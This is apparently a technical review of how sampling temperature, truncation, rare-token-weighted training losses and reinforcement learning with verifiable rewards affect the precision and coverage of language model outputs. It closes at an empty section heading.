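Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L the length of an output in tokens, and Z the largest difference between the scores of any two tokens at one position. At temperature t, every term in the softmax is at least e^(−Z/t) times the largest term, so no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V. An output of L tokens then has a probability of at most (e^(Z/t)/V)^L. Adding up this limit over all acceptable outputs gives the main theorem of Verine and colleagues, which bounds every point on the precision-recall curve:

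α(λ) ≤ ( |Supp D| / V^L ) · e^(ZL/t)  
β(λ) ≤ (1/λ) · ( |Supp D| / V^L ) · e^(ZL/t)

Here |Supp D| is the number of acceptable outputs, so the fraction is the share of all strings of length L that are acceptable. As t grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the bound on precision falls to that tiny share.

The theorem does little to limit precision at the temperatures people normally use. If K tokens are acceptable at every position, the bound on precision becomes (K/V · e^(Z/t))^L, which is below 1 only when t exceeds Z / ln(V/K). With Z = 20 and one acceptable token in a thousand, that threshold is about t = 2.9. Below it, the bound is greater than 1 and doesn't limit precision at all.

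A simplified case is more informative. The target allows K equally likely tokens at each position, and the model matches it everywhere except at two positions. At one of them, the model gives some acceptable tokens too little probability. At the other, it leaks a share ε of its probability to the V − K unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature evens out the acceptable tokens but enlarges the leak. The support precision is

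(1 − ε)^(1/t) / [ (1 − ε)^(1/t) + (V/K − 1)^(1 − 1/t) · ε^(1/t) ]

The factor (V/K − 1)^(1 − 1/t) grows with temperature and with the number of wrong tokens for each right one, so sparsity reduces precision more at higher temperatures. The table uses 999 wrong tokens for each right one and a leak of 1%. At the uneven position, half of the acceptable tokens share 90% of the probability and the other half share 10%.

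| Temperature | Support precision | Recall at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Recall rises by at most 7 points, and by then precision has fallen by 16. More generally, by Proposition 4.3 in the paper, precision falls as t rises when λ is large. When λ is small, recall falls once t passes some value t₀, provided that V is much larger than K or the model is already close to the target.

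Nobody can list all the acceptable tokens in real text, so Verine and colleagues used a strong language model as a stand-in. At each position, they counted how many of the model's most likely tokens were needed to cover a given share of the probability. They took the largest count in each text, then the geometric mean of these counts across texts.

| Probability covered | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
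| CodeContests (programs) | 0.03% | 0.08% | 8.08% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 3.86% | 7.80% | 24.9% |

*Each cell gives the share of the vocabulary needed.*

The estimate for programs depends heavily on the threshold, growing about 270-fold between 90% and 99%. For stories, the estimate reaches a quarter of the vocabulary, so the sparsity assumption fits code better than stories.

### What higher temperatures did in practice

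Verine and colleagues tested the argument on multiplication modulo 97, a task with a known set of right answers. They trained a four-layer model on 25,000 examples in which one half of the digits appeared too rarely as the first digit of the first number. When they raised the temperature, recall rose, peaked and eventually dropped to zero, as the simplified case predicts.

This task has a verifier and a known set of answers, which allow a more exact measure of recall than pass@k, but the paper never checks whether the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 tracks that measure. The gain and recall would probably disagree. Because all samples answer the same request, the gain depends only on precision and peaks when precision is about 4.5%. Above the temperature at which recall peaks, the number of different correct multiplications falls, but the gain would keep rising until precision dropped to about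 4.5%.

On the 165 CodeContests problems, the researchers varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, before and after reinforcement learning that used the results of running the code. Lower temperatures reduced the gain, and they raised pass@1 for every model except the 8B model after reinforcement learning, whose pass@1 barely changed. At higher temperatures, the gain rose slightly or not at all, then fell. Part of the drop in gain at low temperatures is arithmetic, since the gain cannot exceed 1 − pass@1. The drop at high temperatures is better evidence, because that limit rises as pass@1 falls.

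For stories, they fine-tuned Olmo-1B on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts with human-written stories, and measured precision and recall with nearest neighbours. Raising the temperature again improved recall only slightly before reducing it. Truncating the distribution with nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 raised precision from 84.8% to 88.6% but cut recall from 8.6% to 3.3%. At p = 0.5, recall was 0.1%.

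More recent experiments found larger benefits from higher temperatures, up to a point. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that a base model's pass@100 on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with EvalPlus's extra tests, rose to 0.910 at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), Nemotron3-Nano-4B had four attempts at each hard programming problem and solved 42 problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and 34 at 2.5. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, but the quality of a single answer fell in 25 of those 38.

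The range of temperatures that preserves answer quality differs greatly between models, so a result for one model at one temperature is weak evidence about the effect of temperature in general. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B had a pass@64 of 0.88 at a temperature of 1.3 and 0.48 at 1.6. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for an OLMo model and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, but did not change it for Qwen3-1.7B.

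The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model at low temperature solves one problem with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves another, but at a higher temperature solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. Averaged over the two problems, the low temperature gives a higher pass@1 (0.45 against 0.26), but the higher temperature gives a higher pass@100 (0.93 against 0.50). *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that spreading attempts over several temperatures usually improves results only modestly over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

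Solving more problems is different from producing more kinds of solution. At the temperature of 2.6 in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, the structural distance between passing programs was 0.175, compared with 0.264 for a model trained for coverage, and no temperature closed that gap. The trained model's pass@100 was 5 points higher, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found a similar limit for text. At a temperature of about 1.9, OLMo's output had the same conditional entropy, a measure of spread, as its training data, but the distributions still did not match.

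### Valid tokens far down the ranking

Truncation can cut off the wrong tokens that gain probability at a higher temperature, but it works only if the right tokens rank above them. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

In one experiment, researchers stopped a model partway through open-ended writing and had it continue from each candidate in its ranked list of next tokens, always choosing the most likely token after that. A judge model scored each finished text, and a candidate counted as valid if its text cleared a threshold of 9 out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. For any cutoff in the ranked list, local precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and local recall is the share of valid continuations that remain reachable.

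After the opening word "In", the top-ranked next token led to a story set in 2045, and the token ranked 35,007 led to one set in Darth Vader's castle. Both stories got full marks. The token ranked 208 produced "Ineeded to write a story", which scored 7. A probability cutoff low enough to keep the token ranked 35,007 would also keep many tokens like the one ranked 208.

The researchers call this a failure of order calibration. Its effects compound over a long text, as their theorem shows. Call a step hard if every cutoff that keeps the loss of precision below a small amount η must lose at least an amount ρ of recall, with both losses measured as negative logarithms. If a text has m hard steps and its overall precision is at least 1 − δ, then

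recall ≤ exp( −ρ · ( m − (−ln(1 − δ))/η ) )

whenever the inner bracket is positive. Suppose that at each of 50 hard steps, a cutoff must lose either 5% of precision or 10% of recall. If 80% of the texts are to be valid, only about four of the steps can afford to lose precision. The others lose recall, and less than 1% of the valid texts remain reachable.

Across the Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3 families, the area under the local precision-recall curve rose only slightly with model size. With precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. These figures average only three positions and prompts per model, and the judge agreed with human labels on just 81% of 100 texts. If the judge wrongly rejected a fifth of the valid tokens, even a perfectly ordered list would have a measured precision of about 0.8 near the top, so judging errors could explain part of the low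 recall. Local precision also counts every kept token equally, although ordinary sampling would rarely choose the unlikely ones.

To measure the effect of the hidden tokens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an oracle filter that sampled only from tokens already found valid. They applied it to the first two tokens of each text and let the model continue normally. They ran each of the other filters at the most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of the texts valid.

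| Filter | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Fixed number of top tokens | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p (a minimum share of the top token's probability) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle's lead over the second row is small relative to the scores' standard deviations, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.21. The oracle also chose uniformly among the valid tokens, while the other filters kept the model's uneven probabilities, so its advantage combines better token selection with a flatter distribution.

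The researchers treat that unevenness as a separate fault, which they call a failure of shape calibration. It appears in isolation when the model names a random US state. A cutoff set using only the number of valid next tokens reached perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first. Ordinary cutoffs fell short because they are set without that number. When the task was to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, even a cutoff set using the number of valid tokens fell short, so the ranking was wrong too.

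### Losses that give rare tokens more weight

Changing the sampling settings could not fix the problem, so Verine and colleagues changed the training loss. Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log q over the tokens of the reference texts, where q is the probability the model gives each token. In their losses, they multiply each term by a weight w that depends on q, and they treat w as a constant when computing the gradient.

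The weight in c-Div is

w = q^(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 gives ordinary training, and a = 0.5 gives GOLD, an earlier loss that favours precision by giving likely tokens more weight. Values above 1 favour recall by giving likely tokens less weight, and the researchers mostly used 1.4.

The weight in λ-PR, for the token at position l of a text of length L, is

w = λ^((l − 1)/L) · [q ≤ δ] · q / (γ + (1 − γ) · q)  
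δ = γ · λ^(1/L) / ( 1 − (1 − γ) · λ^(1/L) )

The square bracket is 1 if q is at most δ and 0 otherwise, so the loss skips tokens to which the model already assigns a high enough probability. The first factor gives later tokens less weight, and the last reduces the weight of tokens so improbable that they may be errors in the data. When λ = 1, the threshold δ is also 1 and the loss becomes TaiLr, another earlier loss that favours precision. Under TaiLr's assumptions, minimising λ-PR maximises a lower bound on precision and recall at the chosen λ.

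The table gives the weight of the first token in a 500-token text, with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.00001, the settings for Olmo-1B on stories.

| Model's current probability for the token | GOLD | c-Div, a = 1.4 | λ-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 16 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 251 | 0.09 |

For this text, δ is about 0.002, so the λ-PR loss ignores every token the model gives more than a 0.2% chance. This rule is drastic, and the model relies on what it learned in one round of ordinary training before the researchers applied any of these losses. Trunc-R applies a similar idea to whole texts.

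If training with the c-Div loss reached its optimum, the model's distribution q would be proportional to D^(1/a), which is the reference distribution D at temperature a. Heating the reference is better than heating the model, because wrong tokens have zero probability under D and stay at zero, while heating the model magnifies its errors. But a model trained with a = 1.4 should have higher recall at a temperature of 1 because it is, in effect, hotter. To show that the loss has improved the model, researchers have to compare it with the ordinary model at other temperatures too.

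### Comparing whole temperature curves

The same problem arose with earlier text generators. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) examined generative adversarial networks (GANs) that seemed to write better sentences than ordinary language models. One benchmark scored sentences by how likely they were under a known generator, with lower scores being better. The best published GAN scored 6.91 and the ordinary model scored 9.40. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, and at a temperature close to zero it scored 4.58, even though it repeated a single sentence.

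Adding a diversity score does not settle such comparisons, because one model may have better quality and the other more diversity. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. If one model has better quality at every level of diversity, it is the better model. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the use. They suggest the area under the curve as a single score, although it would not show whether the curves cross.

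Ordinary language models beat the GANs along the whole curve of quality against diversity. On news sentences, for example, an ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 had a higher BLEU-4 than LeakGAN (0.51 against 0.44), which indicates better quality, and a lower Self-BLEU-4 (0.59 against 0.67), which indicates more diversity. GAN training had sharply reduced the entropy of the models' output, which made individual sentences look better. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later adopted the temperature sweep and found a GAN that slightly beat the ordinary model on one measure but appeared less diverse on another.

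Caccia and colleagues saw no value in raising an ordinary model's temperature above 1, because ordinary training does not make a model's output less varied than its training data. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to be an assistant does concentrate probability on fewer outputs, which may be why some recent models gain so much from higher temperatures.

Verine and colleagues report the following scores for Olmo-1B on stories at a temperature of 1.

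| Loss | Precision | Recall | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 8.9% | 0.104 |
| Trunc | 85.5% | 8.9% | 0.074 |
| Trunc-R | 85.5% | 9.3% | 0.073 |
| GOLD | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.005 |
| TaiLr | 83.9% | 9.3% | 0.087 |
| c-Div | 54.2% | 11.9% | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3% | 12.6% | 0.096 |

GOLD is an extreme case of collapse, since nearly all its stories are close to human ones but they cover almost none of the human range. Trunc and Trunc-R, which should have opposite effects, have almost identical scores. The λ-PR result is the most convincing because recall rises by 3.7 points at the same precision. The ordinary baseline scored 84.8% precision and 8.6% recall in a separate comparison of decoding methods, so differences of three or four points in precision may be noise, but the rise in recall probably isn't.

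The c-Div row cannot be judged on its own, because its extra recall comes with much lower precision, but the temperature sweeps help. On stories, the recall-oriented losses reached higher recall than ordinary training at the same precision. On the multiplications, the curves were farther out for higher values of a. The evidence was weaker on MathQA-Python, where the gain was the measure of recall. The researchers also note that the new losses can be less stable than ordinary training.

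Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested λ-PR independently on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored Self-BLEU from 0 to 100, and a language model rated quality from 0 to 5. The table shows their results for short stories written by a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality |
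|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |

λ-PR produced the most varied stories, but they were worse than the base model's, and accuracy on factual questions also fell. Klypa and Cherednichenko considered λ-PR unusable and left it out of most later tests. Their own loss, TOFU, sharpens the model's distribution before computing the loss, so that the model itself need not become so sharp. It also gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This weight peaks at a small probability instead of cutting off at a threshold.

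They also measured pass@k alongside the average success rate on mathematics, which separates wider coverage from better accuracy. With Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on the Minerva problems, TOFU raised pass@k from 30.9% to 38.6%, while the average success rate fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. On GSM8K, pass@k rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. A user who can check many answers would prefer the TOFU model to one trained the ordinary way, but a user who reads a single answer would not.

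However, the table of stories gives only one point for each loss. Verine and colleagues propose training for recall and then lowering the temperature to recover precision. A λ-PR model with a Self-BLEU of 3.7 has plenty of variety to lose, and a temperature sweep would show whether its quality matches TOFU's once its variety is reduced to TOFU's level.

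## Reinforcement learning and crossing pass@k curves

The losses described above aim to widen a model's output, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to narrow it, as d'Aliberti and colleagues found on ModeBench. RLVR also raises pass@1, often by a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, and the base models had higher pass@k at large k. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at reaching solutions it already had, while it loses some of the others.

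### The experiment

Yue and colleagues compared each trained model with the model it started from.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

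Most of the trained models were public releases, and most were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above their average. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. They drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23, two sets of school competition problems.

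The pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models crossed on all three kinds of task. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two RL-trained models known for strong results on that benchmark started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as k increased.

### Why the curves cross

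Two pass@k curves can cross when training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it to zero on others. Suppose a base model solves half of a benchmark's problems 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first half to 80%. In the second half, it raises the success rate to 10% on some problems and lowers it to zero on an equal number of others.

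| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Trained model | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at k = 33. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1 or exactly zero, and fewer had a low but nonzero rate.

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose correct answers even when it rewards only correct ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct answers disappear before training has a chance to reinforce them. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. All eight then score the same, so GRPO learns nothing from that problem. Updates from easier problems change the same network and make its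 output more predictable. If these updates remove the rare solution before a group includes it, training does not bring it back.

By this account, the losses should fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, and raising the trained model's temperature should not recover them. The second prediction fits an experiment by Yue and colleagues, who raised the trained models' temperature until their output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

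### How large the loss is

In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. The table shows results over the course of one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | Gain | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 | 34.5% | 96.2% |
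| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 | 76.3% | 95.4% |

*The gain is pass@256 minus pass@1, in percentage points.*

By step 450, the model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. That is more than twice the standard error, even without accounting for both models being tested on the same problems. The gain from pass@1 to pass@256 fell by 23.3 points, but this overstates the loss because 18.1 of those points came from the rise in pass@1.

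The loss also appeared on the training problems themselves, where pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

Some results in the same paper do not fit the claim that base models always come out ahead. Of the six RLVR algorithms used to train Qwen2.5-7B, three reached a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7% on the Omni-MATH test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six beat the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These differences are too small to show that RLVR widened coverage, but they are not evidence that it narrowed coverage. The GRPO entry in this comparison has the same scores as the 150-step checkpoint in the table, so longer training might have changed the order.

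### Whether the base model already had the solutions

In two comparisons, training added too few newly solved problems to make up for those it lost. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a range of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

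Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. They concluded that these reasoning paths were already part of the base model's distribution.

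A sample of two problems is small, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains a token that the base model would choose only once in 10,000 tries, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The solution's perplexity under the base model would then look ordinary, even though the model would almost never write that solution.

Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, so pass@k at large k can detect when training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve.

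### Guessing at large k

A model can reach a high pass@k at large k without reasoning well. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports on a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them with 8,192 attempts per question, but random guessing among the 30 values would reach 99% with only 128.

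This objection mostly doesn't apply to programming, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, although weak tests let wrong programs through. Yue and colleagues point out that the curves crossed in programming too. For the other tasks, they read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and checked whether each problem had at least one with correct reasoning.

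| Problems solved rarely | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

*Each cell gives the number of problems with at least one correctly reasoned solution. The AIME figure for the base model leaves out one unclear case.*

To find the guessable AIME problems, they asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning and dropped the problems it occasionally got right. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems.

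The check makes it unlikely that the base models' lead comes entirely from lucky answers. But one good solution per problem is little evidence of how often correct answers rest on good reasoning, which affects where the curves cross. In the example above, suppose that only a quarter of the base model's correct answers on the hard problems are properly reasoned, while all of the trained model's are. The base model then needs 139 attempts to overtake the trained model, instead of 33.

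### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample as correct only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. It is otherwise estimated in the same way as pass@k.

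Reading thousands of solutions by hand was impractical, so the researchers used an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each chain of thought several times. They then computed the score under three rules, accepting the reasoning if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were.

Under plain pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, as k grew, and in places moved ahead. Under CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The persistent gap suggests that the base model had almost no chance of reasoning correctly on some problems, since it would eventually catch up if its success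 rates were merely lower.

The result did not extend to every benchmark. The trained model's advantage was weak on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found their base model 9 points ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva contains many physics questions and free-form answers.

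Like any verifier, a language model that judges reasoning makes mistakes, and at k = 1,024 even a small rate of false approvals can produce many false successes. Requiring every verdict to be favourable reduces this risk, and the trained model still scored highly under that rule. The researchers also confirmed by hand that the base model often reached right answers through faulty steps.

They offer a theoretical reason why RLVR should favour sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Suppose that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so sound attempts score 1.46 on average and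 unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common.

The argument assumes a large group that contains both right and wrong answers, whereas Zhou's objection concerns problems where groups rarely contain both. The two accounts are compatible, since RLVR could improve reasoning on moderately difficult problems and still lose the ability to solve the hardest ones. Wen and colleagues also say that their theorem covers only the training problems and does not guarantee the same effect on new ones.

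### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues still check only the answer, but they measure how often it is right. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ.

In the crossing-curves example, the base model has a Cover@0.01 of 1 and a Cover@0.5 of 0, while the trained model has 0.75 and 0.5. A program that guesses uniformly at random among 30 answers has a Cover@τ of zero for every τ above 1/30. G-Pass@k, the threshold version of pass@k from Liu and colleagues (2024), approaches Cover@τ as k grows.

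Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k (1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of its derivative, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), from τ = 0 to p. Averaging over problems gives an integral from 0 to 1 in which this derivative weights Cover@τ, the share of problems whose p is at least τ. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 equals the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.01, so pass@256 mostly measures the share of problems a model solves at least about once in a hundred attempts.

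Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RLVR methods on five types of generated math problems and tested it on harder or altered versions. The table shows the averages over the five types.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

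GRPO and GSPO had nearly the same pass@1, but GRPO solved more problems at least occasionally, while GSPO solved more reliably. KL-Cov, which penalises changes to the tokens that contribute most to reducing entropy, scored highest on every measure. On altered versions of the probability questions, the base model was well ahead at large k and at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply by 0.025.

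The trained models' lead in the table does not refute the finding of Yue and colleagues, because both thresholds are far above the success rates that let base models overtake them. A high threshold suits someone who will read only one answer, but it discards the rare solutions that recall is meant to capture.

### Longer training and curriculum training

Yue and colleagues tested the effect of more exploration by raising the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model.

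Evidence from longer training is mixed. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RLVR, found new reasoning patterns but also a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. ProRL suggested that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped too early. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, which reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024.

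In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) interpret ProRL as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model solves. Their method targets problems from which the model learns nothing under RLVR. In each of three rounds, they draw 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never. They choose ten that it solves rarely and ten that it just misses, and train the model briefly on a stronger model's solutions to those 20. They then train it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt fails.

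They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The table shows the change in pass@256 from the base model, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −14.9 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
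| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

*Changes are in percentage points.*

The models vary widely around the averages in the first column. Ordinary RLVR lowered the Llama model's score by 15 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 14, so whether RLVR narrows coverage seems to depend heavily on the starting model. The curriculum raised the average for every model, but it also led to failures on some problems that had been solved before. Llama failed 170 of the 560 problems before the curriculum and 101 after it. It now solved 90 of the original 170, so it must have failed 21 that it could solve before.

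Two things limit what these gains show about reinforcement learning. The stronger model's solutions introduced new material, and Yue and colleagues had found that distillation expands coverage. The base models' scores were also very low. Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 17.7% on MATH500, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problem on the first attempt. The test set-up may have cut off or misread many correct answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from training the models to finish and format their answers.

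### The direction of the divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues trace the narrowing to the objective itself. RLVR often subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model strays from its base model. With b as the strength of the penalty, an answer x earns

R(x) = v(x) − b · log( Q(x) / Q_base(x) )

where v(x) is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Let D_b be the base model's distribution with every correct answer's weight multiplied by e^(1/b), then rescaled to add up to one. The KL divergence from Q to D_b works out as

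KL(Q ‖ D_b) = −(1/b) · E[R] + constant

where the average E is over the model's own answers. Maximising the reward therefore minimises this divergence. As b shrinks, the wrong answers lose all their weight and D_b approaches the base model with its incorrect answers removed, the reference distribution D that Kruszewski and colleagues propose.

So the target is varied, because it keeps every correct answer in the base model's proportions. The problem is the direction of the divergence. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ D), averages over the model's answers, so it penalizes wrong answers but barely penalizes missing ones. The forward divergence, KL(D ‖ Q), has the opposite effect because it averages over the reference.

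In the colouring puzzle with six equally weighted answers, a model that always gives colouring A has a reverse divergence of ln 6, or 1.79, but an infinite forward divergence because it never gives the other five. The even model has a forward divergence of 0.22, but an infinite reverse divergence because it gives invalid colourings 20% of the time. Minimising the reverse divergence favours precision, and minimising the forward divergence favours coverage.

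Both divergences reach zero only when Q equals D, so the direction matters only if the model cannot match D exactly or training stops before it does. Kruszewski and colleagues say they have not separated these two explanations. Many RLVR recipes also set b to zero. Every way of dividing probability among correct answers then earns the same reward, so the objective does not preserve variety.

Their method, α-DPG, interpolates between the two directions with a parameter α. Each sampled answer earns

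r(x) = min( (D(x)/Q(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

The ratio D(x)/Q(x) is above 1 for answers the model gives too rarely, below 1 for those it gives too often, and 0 for wrong answers. Capping the ratio at 10 keeps a few extreme values from destabilising training.

| D(x)/Q(x) | 0 (wrong answer) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | −1 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.62 |
| α = 0.999 | −1 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

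With α near 1, the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, much as in ordinary RLVR. With α at 0.25, a correct answer that the model produces too rarely earns a large reward, and one that it produces ten times too often earns almost as little as a wrong answer. Low α therefore favours coverage. In the c-Div loss of Verine and colleagues, higher values of the parameter a favour recall, so the two parameters are easy to confuse.

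### The Lean experiment

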